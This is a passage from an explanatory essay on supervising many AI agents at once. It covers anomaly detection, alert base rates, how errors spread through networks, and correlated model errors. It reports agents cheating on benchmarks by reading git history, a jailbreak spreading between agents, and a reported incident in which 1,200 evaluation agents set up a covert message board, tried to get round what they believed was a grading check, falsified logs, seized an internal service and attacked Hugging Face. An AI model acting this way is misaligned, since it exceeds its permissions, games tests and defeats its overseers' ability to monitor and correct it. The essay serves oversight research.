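Comparison can still work when agents are doing somewhat different things. Tarapore's foraging robots were searching, signalling, collecting or returning to the nest at different times, and the swarm still identified the faulty robot 84% of the time for six of the seven faults. But all the robots shared the same four activities, and the six questions applied to all of them. Among software agents, a question such as "do the tests pass?" would not apply to one doing a security audit.

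Harmful actions that look ordinary have already caused trouble. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known software faults, some agents ran *git log*, a command that lists a project's past changes, and found the correct fix there. Programmers often use *git log* for good reasons, but here it was cheating because the agents were supposed to work out the fix themselves. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which described it as routine investigation. It recognised the problem only when they also gave it a report of the loophole.

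A detector can also miss a single bad step in a long run. An early version of the detector in *Trajectory Guard* (2026) turned each step of an agent's run into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and looked for runs with an unusual average. F1 scores combine the share of bad runs that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. This version's F1 score stayed below 0.70 because of the averaging. In a run of 50 steps, replacing one good step with a bad one changes the average by only a fiftieth of the difference between the two.

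A version that checked whether each run suited its task reached about 0.82. The task matters because reading 400 files is odd for a spelling correction but normal for an audit. However, this version worked poorly on runs recorded in other formats. It also ignored the order of the steps, so it could not distinguish backing up a database and then deleting it from deleting it and then trying to back it up.

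*TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose language models struggle to tell anomalous runs from normal ones, and that a model trained for this task does better. The study created its anomalous runs by altering normal ones, so the errors in them may differ from those agents make on their own.

### Finding a fair comparison

The most direct remedy is to compare only agents doing the same task. This would have worked well in the Bun port, where many agents were translating files under the same instructions. If one agent took five times as long as the others, or edited files it had not been assigned, the difference would have been a good reason to check its work. A one-off job, such as redesigning a login system, can't be checked this way unless the supervisor pays for several agents to attempt it.

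An agent that repeats a job can be compared with its own past runs. If it updates a company's software libraries every night and normally changes three to five files, a night when it changes 200 deserves attention. This doesn't work for new tasks or for agents that were wrong from the start, and it can miss slow changes. If the number of edits an agent makes grows by 10% a week, it will be 2.6 times as large after ten weeks, though no week will look very different from the one before.

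Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, compares whole groups, such as different models attempting the same tasks, or one model under two conditions. It first splits each run into single actions. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out the names of files and projects. If the names were left in, the actions could end up sorted by project rather than by what the agents were trying to do.

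The tool then places similar summaries near each other on a two-dimensional map. The map has the distortions of any map of transcripts, but here it only guides people to actions worth reading. For each group, the tool calculates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average for the other groups:

difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

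A large difference means the group is doing something the others rarely do. A person reads a few of those actions and decides whether they are a problem. This comparison can reveal a behaviour that is common within the group, which a search for rare actions within that group would miss.

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three sources. In Commit0, agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. In ImpossibleBench, they can pass the tasks only by cheating. The third source was a comparison of the model iQuest-Coder with four others on SWE-bench, where old files had accidentally left the fixes visible. The table shows how many actions, on average, a reviewer would have to read to find the first confirmed case of cheating.

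| How the reviewer chooses what to read | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without the summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope required reading 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random sampling did. Comparing groups helped most on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of actions were cheating. The standard method, HDBSCAN, scored each action by how poorly it fitted the clusters formed by the other groups. It did worse than Hodoscope, even though Zhong and colleagues used the right answers to choose its settings. It ranks a harmless oddity as highly as a concentrated pattern of cheating.

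On Commit0, the tool led to the discovery that the model MiniMax-M2.5 had been copying the original code from the project's history. One cluster belonged almost entirely to that model. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost 12 or 13 points each.

These results are impressive, but Zhong and colleagues did the reviewing themselves and know what cheating looks like, and a fixed rule decided which actions counted in the table. More importantly, finding the first case reveals a kind of misbehaviour, not every agent that does it. Zhong and colleagues warn that something a single agent does once may not form a visible cluster, and that a fault equally common in every group produces a weaker signal.

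The tool therefore suits regular reviews, such as a monthly check for new behavior among the agents. It is much less suited to catching a single agent that is about to delete a database.

Once a review has found a pattern, people can tell an automatic monitor to look for it, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several language-model monitors on ImpossibleBench. With false alarms held at 5%, the share of cheating runs caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made GPT-5.4-mini focus on particular tricks.

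### Why most alerts are false when failures are rare

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents, of which 5 are failing. Its detector catches 90% of failing agents and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones.

| | Agents | Chance of an alert | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Sound | 995 | 2% | 19.9 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **24.4** |

Only four or five of the 24 alerts are real. If each takes five minutes to check, the supervisor spends two hours on them, most of it looking at agents that are fine.

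The detector is about as accurate as the one in Tarapore's swarm, but failures are ten times rarer here, so a smaller share of its flags are correct. In a swarm of 20 robots with one faulty member, a detection rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 2% give an average of 0.89 correct flags and 0.38 false ones at any moment. About 70% of the flags are therefore correct, compared with 18% among the 1,000 agents.

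For the same reason, a good benchmark score can be misleading. If half the runs in a test are bad, 98% of the alerts from a detector with these rates will be correct, and its F1 score will be 0.94. With 5 failing agents in 1,000, the same detector's F1 score is 0.31, because failures are much rarer than in the benchmark.

Without the added examples, GPT-5.4-mini reached 86% detection and 5% false alarms. At those rates, there would be about 54 alerts, four of them real, and checking them all would take four and a half hours. The rates come from a benchmark designed to provoke cheating, so they may not hold for everyday failures.

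Repeated checks can produce more false alerts. If the detector ran every hour of an eight-hour day and flagged a different 2% of sound agents each time, it would produce about 160 false alerts, which would take more than 13 hours to review. In practice, many alerts would be about the same agents, such as the security auditor, and a supervisor could clear those once for the whole task.

Still, a detector can be useful even if most of its alerts are false. Without it, the supervisor would have to check about 900 randomly chosen agents to find 4.5 of the 5 failing ones, which would take 75 hours instead of two. Since each alert has an 18% chance of being real, a five-minute check is worthwhile if catching a failure saves more than about 27 minutes.

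A second check could shorten the list. If it also caught 90% of the failing agents that reached it and cleared 90% of the sound ones, about six alerts would be left, four of them real. The supervisor would need half an hour to review them, but the share of failing agents caught would fall from 90% to 81%. Anthropic filters far more heavily, passing only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 to a person. The estimates for two checks assume that their mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the agent's own account of its work, they will probably both clear an agent that wrongly reported success.

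### When people stop answering alerts

The two-hour estimate assumes that the supervisor examines the twenty-fourth alert as carefully as the first. People who work with unreliable alarms, for example in hospitals and control rooms, often respond more slowly or begin to ignore them, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. If a supervisor answered only about 18% of alerts, the share that are usually real, and chose them at random, they would find on average fewer than one of the five failing agents, even though the detector catches 90% of them.

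Bahodi studied people who monitored several robots at once, with and without warnings. The results suggest that people look more at alerts when the interface shows them explicitly. More noticeable alerts help when the problem is real, but a false alert can draw attention in the same way, leaving the supervisor with less attention for the other agents.

Alerts would be more useful if they included the evidence, such as the action that triggered them and the group the agent was compared with. A supervisor who sees that the detector compared a security audit with 97 bug fixes can dismiss the alert in seconds instead of five minutes.

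The detector can also be more sensitive for some agents than for others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 agents can only edit drafts and 100 have access to live systems. An organisation could accept false alarms from 5% of the agents with live access but only 0.5% of the others. That would give about ten false alerts instead of twenty, and the detector would be more sensitive where a missed failure does the most harm. It would miss more failures among the agents that edit drafts, but people can usually still correct that work afterwards.

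## What changes when the agents talk to each other?

Comparing agents with one another works best if each one works independently. When agents can exchange messages, one agent's mistake or plan can spread to hundreds of others. Robots in a swarm also influence one another, but their messages are so simple that an engineer can calculate how fast the influence will spread. Nobody can yet do that reliably for agents that write to each other in ordinary language, so a supervisor has to watch the agents' messages as well as the agents themselves.

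### Why influence in a swarm is predictable

Flocking robots all follow the same averaging rule and receive messages only from neighbours in range. An engineer can therefore draw the swarm as a graph, with a point for each robot and a line between any two in range, and use it to calculate how fast the robots will agree.

In the earlier row of four robots, each round of averaging eventually leaves about 73% of the disagreement, so the disagreement halves roughly every two rounds. In a row of 20, halving it takes about 79 rounds, because information from one end has to pass through every robot in between. If all 20 were in range of each other, they would agree after one round. (The percentage is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averaging weights, which is 0.73 for the row of four and 0.991 for the row of 20.)

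The rule also limits the damage one robot can do. The robot at the end of the row of four has a weight of 20% in the final heading, so if its first heading is off by 10 degrees, the flock ends up off by 2 degrees. The exception is a leader that ignores its neighbours, because it turns the whole flock.

### What open language adds

A message between software agents can contain a fact, a request, an order, a working program or an argument for doing something else. How the receiving agent responds depends on its model, its task and everything else it has read, rather than on a fixed rule.

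Software agents also aren't limited by communication range. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 agents and 719,400 for 1,200. In a large robot swarm, most pairs are out of range of each other, but if 1,200 software agents share a message board, each can reach the other 1,199 through its one connection to the board. A supervisor who looked only at direct messages would see no contact between them. A post also stays on the board after its author stops running, whereas a robot that shuts down stops sending.

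Errors also behave differently. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) models how errors build up in groups of agents and includes a case that resembles a flock. If agents average *k* independent estimates of a number, the variance of the error falls to 1/*k* of its original size, so averaging four estimates halves the typical error. According to the paper, this prediction can fail if the agents share a bias or if the task has sharp branches, as many software tasks do. An agent deciding whether to delete a database can't average "delete" and "keep", and one false statement about a backup can reverse its decision.

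The paper also measures agreement (the average gap between the agents' answers) separately from accuracy (their accumulated distance from the true value). If three agents persuade a fourth to adopt a wrong figure, the gap falls to zero while the error grows. A supervisor who sees all the agents agree should therefore ask whether they checked the claim separately or got it from each other.

### How errors spread through a team

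*From Spark to Fire* (2026) borrows a model from epidemiology to describe how an error spreads. In each round, an agent that holds the error drops it with probability *δ* and passes it to each of its contacts with probability *β*. While few agents hold the error, it grows if

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

where *ρ*, the spectral radius of the network, is a number that rises as the agents become better connected. Suppose there are 20 agents, messages travel both ways, and agents drop an error half the time (*δ* = 0.5). The formula gives these thresholds:

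| Connections among 20 agents | *ρ* | The error grows if *β* is above |
|---|---|---|
| A row, each agent linked to its neighbours | 1.98 | 25% |
| A star, 19 agents linked to one in the centre | 4.36 | 11% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 19 | 3% |

The comparison assumes that a message is equally persuasive however many agents receive it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) instead gives each sender a fixed total strength to divide among its links. A sender with nineteen links, each at a nineteenth of that total, then spreads an error no more easily than a sender with two links at half the total each, so the sparse network loses its advantage. A message board seems closer to the first assumption, because a post takes the same effort to write whether two agents read it or 200.

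*From Spark to Fire* compared its model with errors in real teams of agents connected in four patterns, and the predicted curves stayed largely within the uncertainty of the measurements. For teams organised around a central agent, the best fit had a *δ* of zero, and the error had reached every agent by the end. If agents never drop an error, any positive *β* is enough for it to spread, and the connections affect only how long that takes. The fit suggests that these teams have nothing like the averaging rule that dilutes a single robot's error, though matching a few curves doesn't prove that agents behave like carriers of a disease.

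Harmful instructions can spread the same way. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility* cites an earlier demonstration, Agent Smith, in which a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) spread through a population of agents that met in random pairs.

### When a central agent checks the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models and six sets of tasks. They gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. Agents in independent teams never communicated, and the system joined their results without comparing them. Agents in decentralised teams debated with each other. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results.

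Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that, compared with a single agent, errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factors also had no significant relationship with performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

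The independent agents didn't communicate, so their factor of 17.2 can't be due to errors spreading between them. Kim and colleagues attribute it to individual mistakes that entered the final result unchecked. An orchestrator can catch such mistakes, but *From Spark to Fire* found that an error could reach everyone in a centralised team. Both results can hold if the orchestrator catches some errors and passes on others, for example by repeating a worker's false claim in its next instructions to the whole team.

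### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

These experiments used small teams, and the best evidence about a large population comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from each other. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents used an unsanctioned message board in a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

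The board began when an agent asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about one every nine seconds. Many more agents joined over the next few days, partly because OpenAI launched new batches, so the growth doesn't measure how readily participation spread from one agent to another.

Agents seem to have looked for help because they were stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer they were allowed to work.

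Several different things spread through the messages:

- **A plan.** One agent organised hundreds of others to look for ways to cheat the evaluation. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with this one.
- **A false belief.** The agents thought that an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check how they had got their answers. OpenAI did no such check. Agents passed the belief on to newcomers, and much of the board's effort over several days went into getting round a check that did not exist.
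- **A convention.** One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without knowing of the first attempt, set one up and asked others to leave replies there. The idea later spread, and METR found an agent that inspected a mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and copied the pattern. METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.
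- **Persuasion.** Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but produce information for the group. One recruit hesitated to give up its remaining budget, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

Agents corrected each other too. When one claimed to have found a pattern in the interruptions to their machines, others quickly showed that the claim was wrong. But a different agent made another false forecast and persuaded some agents to rush their plans. METR's counts don't show whether communication spread errors more often than it corrected them.

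On July 11, agents quickly joined the attack after one of them confirmed a way to get data out of Hugging Face's systems. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 were following a direct assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR did not check the classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, blocking orders from one agent to another would not have kept most agents from joining, because a shared discovery was enough to attract them.

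The figures also show that outlier detection depends on which agents are compared. Most agents on the board that afternoon attacked, so a supervisor who looked only at that group could have concluded that the attackers were behaving normally. Among the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation, the attackers were a small minority and might have stood out.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

People at OpenAI saw signs that the agents were communicating well before July 11. According to OpenAI's report, an earlier message board began on May 12, when an agent asked for a missing file. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using that board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

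On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The volume of activity brought the service down on July 4. Responders took it offline the next day after finding that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and started a fresh copy without the old messages. It resumed the evaluations on July 7, and by the next day agents had started a new board.

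At the time, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand how significant the communication was. OpenAI's next relevant alert came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems and three days after it announced the breach. On July 20, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents and stopped the evaluation.

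Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alerts that reached responders concerned network scanning, an outage and unusual account use. Each was a good reason to look for a security fault, but none measured how many agents were reading the same messages or working on the same plan.

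OpenAI has since extended the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects a problem. Staff who are paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June evaluation continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop, but under the new rule somebody has to establish that it is safe to continue. The rule will also stop some harmless runs, since most alerts are likely to be false when failures are rare.

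According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and METR did not check it. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident.

### What a supervisor has to observe

The incident suggests three things to track besides the individual agents. Nobody has tested a display of these three things with people supervising a large population of agents, so the recommendations here are inferences.

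The first is **who reads whom**. A message has no effect until another agent reads it, so a record of messages sent is not enough. The first mailbox on the board received nothing, while a single useful post redirected hundreds of agents. Diagrams of how a team is supposed to communicate can also mislead. In *COOP²* (2026), a framework for studying cooperation between agents, a "chain" means that agents speak in order and each message goes to every later agent. A chain of five agents therefore has ten links, rather than the four it would have if each agent passed its message only to the next. A supervisor should build the graph from records of which agents read which messages.

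A supervisor also needs a list of **shared stores**, the places where one agent can leave something for another to find. Unofficial stores are harder to list than official channels. The July agents used a service intended to supply software, and an earlier board from the same evaluation was in a different part of that service. They also exchanged some files on outside sites. The supervisor has to clear these stores as well as watch them. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service.

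A store's size is a poor guide to its contents. The July board held about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files, and METR reduced the entries to about 70,000 messages and files. Even these averaged about ten a minute, so nobody could have followed the board by reading it.

Following **the spread of a claim or plan** is more practical. Suppose one of 20 agents writes in a shared document that last night's backup succeeded, and within an hour six others have made plans that rely on it. A display of claims would show six agents depending on one unchecked statement, while a display of individual agents would show only six sensible plans. Tracking communication takes attention, but it can also save some, since the supervisor could check the backup once instead of reviewing six plans.

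The supervisor has to distinguish agents that copied an idea from agents that came up with it independently. METR concluded that one agent had copied the mailbox idea, because its reasoning referred to an existing mailbox, and that two others had probably invented it separately. Without a record of what each agent read and when, the three cases would look the same.

The record also has to be trustworthy, and the two reports differ on whether it is. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions, though all were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Either way, it would be safer to record reads and writes in the shared service itself and store that record where agents can't change it.

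### Would isolation solve the problem?

Preventing communication is usually the right remedy for these problems when agents have unrelated tasks, since they have little to gain from talking. It can be hard to do, however. The July agents were supposed to be isolated and ran on separate machines, but they could still communicate through an internal service they all used. After that service was replaced, they found another way to communicate.

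OpenAI's investigation suggests why they tried. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that some generalised this habit to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. In rare cases, training then reinforced the behaviour. Isolation therefore has to cover every service the agents share and hold up even though they may look for each other.

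It also has a cost when agents work on the same task. Kim and colleagues' results show how each kind of team changed the success rate, compared with a single agent:

| Task | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software faults | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
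| Planning in a game | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Isolated teams did worst on five of the six sets of tasks. In web research, they succeeded about 21% of the time, compared with about 35% for teams that debated. The exception was the set of command-line tasks, where isolated teams did slightly better than a single agent (+1.7%) and centralised teams did much worse (−19.2%).

The comparison probably overstates how much isolation hurts performance, because nobody compared the isolated agents' results before combining them. A person or program that picked the best result might recover much of the loss. Communication also uses more tokens. Independent teams used 58% more tokens than a single agent, whereas decentralised and centralised teams used 263% and 285% more. A single agent did as well as or better than the centralised team on three of the five tasks in the table, and came within a percentage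 point or two on a fourth, so it makes sense to ask whether a task needs a team before deciding how the agents should communicate.

Isolation also prevents agents from warning each other. On the July board, one agent tried a risky experiment and never came back, and others told everyone not to repeat it. Their project was illegitimate, but a similar warning in an authorised project could stop 20 agents from making the same mistake one after another.

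OpenAI concluded that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. For a joint project, a reasonable compromise is to give the agents one official channel, log what each one reads and writes there, and block them from writing to any other service they share. The Bun port's 64 agents worked under a similar compromise. They were split among four separate copies of the code, so an accident in one copy could disrupt at most 16 of them.

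## What happens when many agents run on the same model?

Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so they can fail together even if they never exchange a message. In several experiments, ten copies of a model gave little more independent evidence than one or two would have. This undermines any check that relies on agents agreeing with each other. Because the agents share a model, though, a single repair to it can reach all of them.

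### Why a swarm can afford to lose robots

Suppose each robot fails with probability *p*, the faults are unrelated, and any one robot could finish the job alone. A swarm of *N* robots then fails only if every robot does:

reliability = 1 − *p*^*N*

If each robot fails 10% of the time, three robots succeed 99.9% of the time.

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, give this formula and explain why it is too optimistic. Many swarm behaviours need several working robots, and some faults affect the healthy robots too. In their swarm, the robots kept within radio range of each other as they moved towards a target. A robot that lost all power became an obstacle for the others to go round. A robot whose motors failed while its radio still worked was more harmful, because the others tried to stay in contact with it, which could hold the whole swarm in place.

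If one anchored robot is enough to stop the swarm, the formula becomes

reliability = (1 − *a*)^*N* − *p*^*N*

where *a* is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and *p* is now the chance that it fails completely. With *a* at 0.1% and *p* at 10%, reliability is 99.6% for three robots but only about 90% for 100, since each extra robot is another possible anchor. (This is too pessimistic, because their simulations suggested that a swarm can sometimes pull free.)

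Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested a similar problem on ten real robots moving towards a beacon. The swarm took an average of 387 seconds to leave behind a robot that had failed completely, and 879 seconds when only the robot's motors had failed. When two robots had motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in just six of ten runs. Extrapolating from these ten-robot experiments, they estimated that a 40-robot swarm would be about 50% reliable. They concluded that large swarms need active ways of dealing with faulty members. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, also calls an active approach essential for long-term autonomy.

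In these cases, the effects of a few separate faults spread through the swarm. A design error shared by all the robots is a different problem. Winfield and Nembrini distinguish random faults, such as a broken motor, from design errors, and they analyse redundancy only as a protection against random faults. Their robots were identical, so a mistake in the control program would have been present in every robot, including any added for redundancy.

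### What software agents have in common

Software agents usually share much more than a control program. They may have the same model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's answers), standing instructions, tools and reference documents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends listing each of these as a shared dependency, tracking its versions and having someone independent review it, because a change to any of them affects every agent that uses it.

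The provider can also make changes that the supervisor did not choose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines AI risks from an insurer's perspective, points out that a flaw at one large provider could quickly reach every application built on its models. Withdrawing a widely used model could change the risks for many businesses at once.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call failures of this kind "monoculture collapse". In their hypothetical example, five agents look for fraud in different roles, such as monitoring transactions and scoring risk, but all five are variants of one model. When criminals find wording that the model misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Separating the agents would not help, because the error comes from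 the model they share and not from one agent persuading another.

A shared tool can have the same effect without any mistake by the model. Suppose a price-lookup tool starts returning cents instead of dollars. Every agent that uses it will record prices 100 times too high, even if the agents run on different models.

### How many independent agents?

A standard formula converts a group with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent members. If *n* agents have equally variable errors with an average correlation of *r*, then

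variance of the average error = (variance of one error / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Averaging *m* independent agents would divide the variance by *m*. Setting the two results equal gives the effective number of agents:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 1,000 agents with *r* = 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Another thousand agents would add almost nothing, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

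If each agent fails 1% of the time and the correlation *r* between their failures is only 0.1, learning that one agent has failed raises the chance that another has failed too from 1% to about 11%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how accurate voting is. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a vote among correlated agents as a vote among the effective number of independent agents. The last column below uses that approximation for agents that are each right 70% of the time.

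| Correlation (*r*) | 10 agents count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as | Majority of 1,000 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Almost always |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 70% |

At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand votes are about as reliable as one. But the effective number measures only the evidence in the agents' combined answers. Correlation doesn't reduce the amount of work the agents do when each has a separate task.

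### Ten failures or a thousand

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and the chance of more than 20 failing is below 0.2%. If the failures have a single shared cause, all 1,000 agents fail on 1% of days and none fail on the rest.

The average is ten failures a day in both cases. If repairing the damage from one failed agent takes half an hour, ten failures take five hours and a thousand take 500. An organisation that keeps two people on hand for repairs has enough staff for ten failures but far too few for a thousand.

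The shared fault is also harder to discover in advance. Independent failures appear on the first day, so the supervisor soon learns how common they are. With the shared fault, there is about an even chance that 69 days will pass without a failure. A supervisor could reasonably take that record as proof that the agents are safe and reduce checks before the first bad day.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends that organisations treat failures among agents on one model as almost perfectly correlated, and not assume that having many agents reduces the risk. This cautious assumption is sensible for setting financial reserves, but the measured correlations for ordinary mistakes are lower.

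### How correlated are the errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

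Some of this agreement could come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors. Accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones even after accounting for these similarities.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because good models agree often simply by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A simple version of the measure is

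similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

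The agreement rates and the similarity score can't serve as *r* in the formula, but Kim, Garg and colleagues also measured a correlation. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between each model's ratings and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

Several newer studies also measure correlations, some between copies of the same model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*). Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one agent answering alone (70%). Across four families of small models, errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

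They traced part of the correlation to preference training, a common stage in which developers train a model to favour answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The questions were designed to test for common misconceptions, which may have made all the correlations higher than they would be on other questions.

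*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, helps explain what *r* measures. On any single question, the random variation in one copy's answer was almost unrelated to that in another's. But copies of a model shared its typical error on each question, so their errors across all the questions correlated at 0.91. Asking more copies averages out the random variation but not the shared error.

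Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions.

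| Study | Task | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Choosing the true answer | 0.68 (ten count as 1.4) | 0.40 (2.2) |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Numerical estimates | 0.91 (1.1) | 0.59 (1.6) |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | Not reported | 0.39 (2.2) |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | Not reported | 0.77 (1.3) |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At those levels, ten people would be equivalent to between three and five independent forecasters.

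Even these correlations can understate the risk of every model failing at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on a mixed set of questions and found that all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of them. A standard statistical model, given their average pairwise correlation of 0.46, predicted 0.11%. An average over pairs can hide a small group of tasks on which every model fails and using several gives no protection.

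All these experiments gave the agents the same short questions, whereas agents in a large population often do different tasks over many steps. Their everyday mistakes may be less correlated, because a weakness in the model affects only the tasks that involve it. A faulty update or tool could still affect nearly every agent. Using any *r* in the table as an estimate for a working population is therefore risky.

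### Agreement and voting

A supervisor who can't check an answer might ask several agents and trust it if they agree. Kohli's results show that this can mislead. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independence would have predicted fewer than one. Unanimity was still useful evidence, since the panel's accuracy on all the items was only 72%.

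Methods that gave more weight to the votes of the more accurate models closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent models would have achieved. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and better on another (84.2% against 77.7%), because the weaker models could outvote it.

Voting among copies of one model can correct occasional errors, but not a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a large enough vote will almost certainly produce the right answer. But if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time,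 adding votes makes the wrong result more certain.

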